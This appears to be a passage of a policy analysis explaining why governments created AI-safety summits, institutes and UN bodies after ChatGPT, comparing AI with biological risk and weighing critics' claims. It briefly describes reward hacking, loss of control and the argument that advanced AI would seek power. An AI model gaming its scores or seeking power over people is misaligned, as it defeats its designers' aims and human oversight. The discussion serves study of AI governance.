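Ulnicane (2024) compared the Hiroshima process, OECD reports and the Bletchley summit in *Governance fix?*. She found that governments mostly framed generative AI as a matter of managing risk, that a few rich countries dominated the work, and that the public had little part in it. Of the three, only Bletchley concentrated on extreme dangers. A jump in AI's abilities explains the timing of this activity, but governments could have responded with rules on copyright, jobs and disinformation alone.

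In March 2023 the British government published plans for light regulation of AI by existing authorities, but by June it was organising a safety summit. Cheung's analysis of British policy, *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025), attributes this shift to a sense of crisis and to the portrayal of AI as a threat to humanity. Such an analysis can show that ministers adopted this idea, but not what they would have done without it.

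### Warnings from scientists and company heads

The Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, organised the extinction statement, a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

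If such warnings mattered, officials should have repeated them when they proposed new institutions, and three did:

- **António Guterres.** In June 2023, the UN secretary-general said that the experts' warnings had to be taken seriously, and announced plans for his advisory body on AI.
- **Ursula von der Leyen.** In September, the president of the European Commission quoted the sentence in a speech to the European Parliament and proposed a scientific panel like the one on climate change.
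- **Rishi Sunak.** In October, the British prime minister quoted it in the speech in which he announced the AI Safety Institute. He added that people need not lose sleep over the danger yet.

This is the best evidence that fear of extinction was part of the cause, but it is not conclusive, because politicians also choose quotations to justify decisions they have already made. Britain had announced its taskforce five weeks before the statement appeared. When Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, his office recorded that the risks they discussed ranged up to "existential threats", according to *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*. The statement came six days later, so it cannot have given him the idea, but the three executives might have.

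Officials became more cautious as the summit approached. The Government Office for Science (2023) consulted more than 50 experts for a paper on how AI might develop by 2030. Its documents said there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from misaligned or poorly controlled future systems, according to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics*. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* acknowledged that some experts thought certain risks were overstated. The Bletchley Declaration did not mention extinction.

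The AI industry's appeals in 2026 were more specific. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter arguing that society might need the option to "buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow down, and Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

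Amodei's essay ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest was the ban on a few dangerous uses that he later proposed to the Security Council. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that develop better versions of themselves would be harder still.

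He also described the holdout problem much as Bostrom had in 2002. He argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

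These appeals came nearly three years after Bletchley and a year after the UN created its scientific panel, so they cannot explain why those institutions exist. They probably increased the number of speeches about AI in the 2026 General Debate.

### From Bostrom's writing to government offices

Researchers who study existential risk had worried about AI long before ChatGPT. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, date the concept of existential risk to the early twenty-first century and cite Bostrom's 2002 paper. Several people connect his work to governments and companies:

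- Toby Ord, who contributed to Guterres's *Our Common Agenda*, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005.
- Jade Leung helped lead a research group on AI governance at the same institute and later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI safety institute.
- Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, then joined a think tank and advised British officials before Bletchley, according to a profile in TIME.
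- Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on his blog months before he co-founded OpenAI. He was among the executives who met Sunak in May 2023.

People who knew Bostrom's ideas were advising governments or running the companies that governments consulted. This does not prove that officials would have acted differently without them. In 1951, long before Bostrom's work, Alan Turing raised the idea that machines might take control. Hinton said the abilities of recent language models had changed his mind about how soon the danger might arrive.

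None of these links involves Bostrom's recommendation for an international framework. He had asked states to share the cost of reducing every existential risk, but only concern about one hazard on his list reached governments, and even that took a long time. His ideas were available to diplomats well before most of them had a reason to use them. Bostrom spoke about AI at a UN event in New York in October 2015, and seven years later only five delegations mentioned the subject in the General Debate.

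When ChatGPT gave states a reason to coordinate, AI safety researchers already had tests and proposals to offer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose concerns engineers later turned into technical problems. One is "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. A government institute can test for that, but it can do little with a philosophical argument. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), a workshop report, attributes the field's influence on summits and safety institutes to tests that produce numbers and proposals that fit into existing rules.

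Money also helped. The Future of Life Institute received more than 600 million dollars for work on existential risk from AI, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* notes that donors in this field put unusual weight on technical problems over social ones, which may be one reason governments created testing institutes so readily. An anonymous researcher quoted in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* complained that people in Washington were hearing about existential risk so often that they were coming to assume it was likely without asking whether it existed. The campaign group ControlAI reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the lawmakers it met gave its campaign their public support. That rate is high, but it is the group's own figure, and politicians who accept such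 a meeting may be more sympathetic than most.

The network's influence was also limited. Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, used case studies of the United States and China from 2015 to 2024 to ask why AI safety researchers had not gained lasting influence in either country. He concluded that competition between the two powers pushed their advice aside. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 25 American texts and statements, suggests how this can happen. Some speakers described AI as a risk to manage with ordinary rules, while others spoke of a threat from particular adversaries that justified extraordinary measures. People who are alarmed about AI may therefore want either to restrain it or to build it before China does.

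### Ambitious hosts, gaps in the rules and cheap promises

Sunak had other reasons to hold a summit. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) called British leadership on AI safety something of a coup for him, since few people would have expected other countries to accept it at the height of the Brexit crisis. If hosts' ambitions mattered most, the agenda should have changed with each host, and it did in Paris and New Delhi, where governments talked mainly about investment and access. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes how Britain's own priorities changed too. A host's ambition can explain a summit's location and agenda, but not why the United States and China both came to Bletchley or why the UN set up its own panel.

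Governments may also have built new institutions for AI because none existed for the most capable models and for loss of control, while other hazards already had treaties. Broader international work on AI had begun years before ChatGPT. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, point to UNESCO's recommendation and to a 2021 report in which the UN's human rights office called for moratoriums on selling and using AI systems that put human rights at high risk. Concern about human rights had therefore been enough to put AI on the UN's agenda, without fears of extinction. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes Bletchley's focus on extreme risks as a complement to the broader work of the UN, the OECD and the G20.

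But the lack of a treaty is not enough to make states create an institution. Supervolcanoes have no treaty either, but no prime minister has held a summit on them.

The promises were easy for states to make, which helps explain the form coordination took. It doesn't explain why governments chose AI, since a declaration on supervolcanoes would have been just as easy to sign. If states were willing to act only when little was required of them, many should have signed declarations and few should have accepted binding limits. That describes the summits, the safety institutes and the UN's AI bodies quite well. It also fits the dissertation of the political scientist Nathan Sears, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Sears asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to humanity, and found that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great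 powers agree. Signing the Bletchley Declaration was not an extraordinary action, so the United States and China could both do it while remaining rivals.

### Why biological risk produced less

Biological risk makes a useful comparison because several of the same causes were present:

| | Advanced AI | Biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recent shock | ChatGPT | Covid-19, with over seven million reported deaths |
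| Prominent expert warning | The 2023 extinction statement | The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria |
| Interest from existential-risk researchers | Strong | Strong |
| Institutions before the shock | None for frontier models | The Biological Weapons Convention, the WHO and its health regulations |
| Main additions since 2020 | Summits, safety institutes, a UN panel and dialogue | The Pandemic Agreement, not yet in force, and a World Bank fund |

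The biological additions deal with outbreaks of any origin and with sharing medicines fairly, and none is mainly about a pathogen that could end civilisation. Covid was a far greater shock than the release of a chatbot, so neither a shock nor an expert warning is enough to produce institutions aimed at preventing extinction. The network of researchers cannot be the whole explanation either, because the same people were warning governments about both risks. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, for example, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI.

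The clearest difference is that governments had taken the easy steps on biology long before 2023, but not those on frontier AI. A biological weapons ban without inspectors took effect in 1975, and voluntary reports began in 1987. The next steps, such as inspections or a duty to share vaccines, threaten trade secrets, profits or sovereignty, and states have argued about them for years. On frontier AI, governments in 2023 could still sign a declaration or open a testing institute without giving up anything important.

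The gap in the rules and how easy it was to fill together explain the contrast better than either does alone. ChatGPT's release explains the timing, and the involvement of scientists, company heads and existential-risk researchers helps explain why much of the early effort went into loss of control and other extreme dangers. This is only one comparison, and the two hazards differ in other ways. AI could also create great wealth, so governments had commercial reasons to attend meetings about it that they did not have for mirror bacteria.

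AI and biosecurity also overlap. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI was unusually specific about biosecurity. Developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data at a thousandth of the computing power that triggered reporting for other models. The safety institutes also test whether chatbots can help someone make a biological weapon. AI institutions have therefore provided some of the new protection against engineered pathogens.

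If coordination on AI started quickly because the first steps demanded little of states, it should slow down once states have taken them, as it did for biological weapons. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Its recommendations include preparing for a crisis by giving safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and developing ways to shut models down. On that view, governments could take the easy steps before any disaster but may need one before they accept binding limits.

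### Whether talk of extinction served the companies

Some critics say the attention to extinction displaces concern for harm already happening. Crooked Timber objected that the idea of safety behind the Bletchley summit ignored people wronged by today's systems and looked hundreds of years ahead. That time span is an exaggeration, since the British government's scenarios for the summit went only to 2030. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to focusing only on human-level AI. It also thinks the movements most concerned with the distant future receive disproportionate resources because their views suit Silicon Valley.

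The other complaint is that the warnings help the companies that give them. In September 2026 David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks opposes a slowdown and many of the summit's critics wanted stricter regulation, but they share this suspicion.

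*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the displacement argument into steps, starting from the premise that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, and shifts attention to future risks. The reply is that each effect may have another cause. Companies in many industries promote their products and lobby for lenient rules without mentioning extinction. Many people other than executives also worry about AI, and Bostrom's 2002 warning came 13 years before OpenAI was founded.

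Later events only partly support the displacement argument. The Council of Europe finished its human rights convention after Bletchley, the EU's AI Act covers both discrimination and systemic risk, and much of the UN panel's first report concerned present harm. British ministers told their safety institute to leave bias aside, but they did so to make room for work on security and crime rather than extinction.

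There is better evidence that companies benefited from the form the early agreements took. Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides for itself when a model is too dangerous. That is a reason to have someone else make such decisions, whether or not the executives who signed the 2023 statement were sincere.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the case for AI risk should be as strong as the official concern about it, and disputes recent versions of one of the main arguments, that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power over people. If this criticism is right, governments were alarmed for a poor reason. That would weaken the case for a strict treaty much more than the case for testing models, which costs little and can also find ordinary faults.
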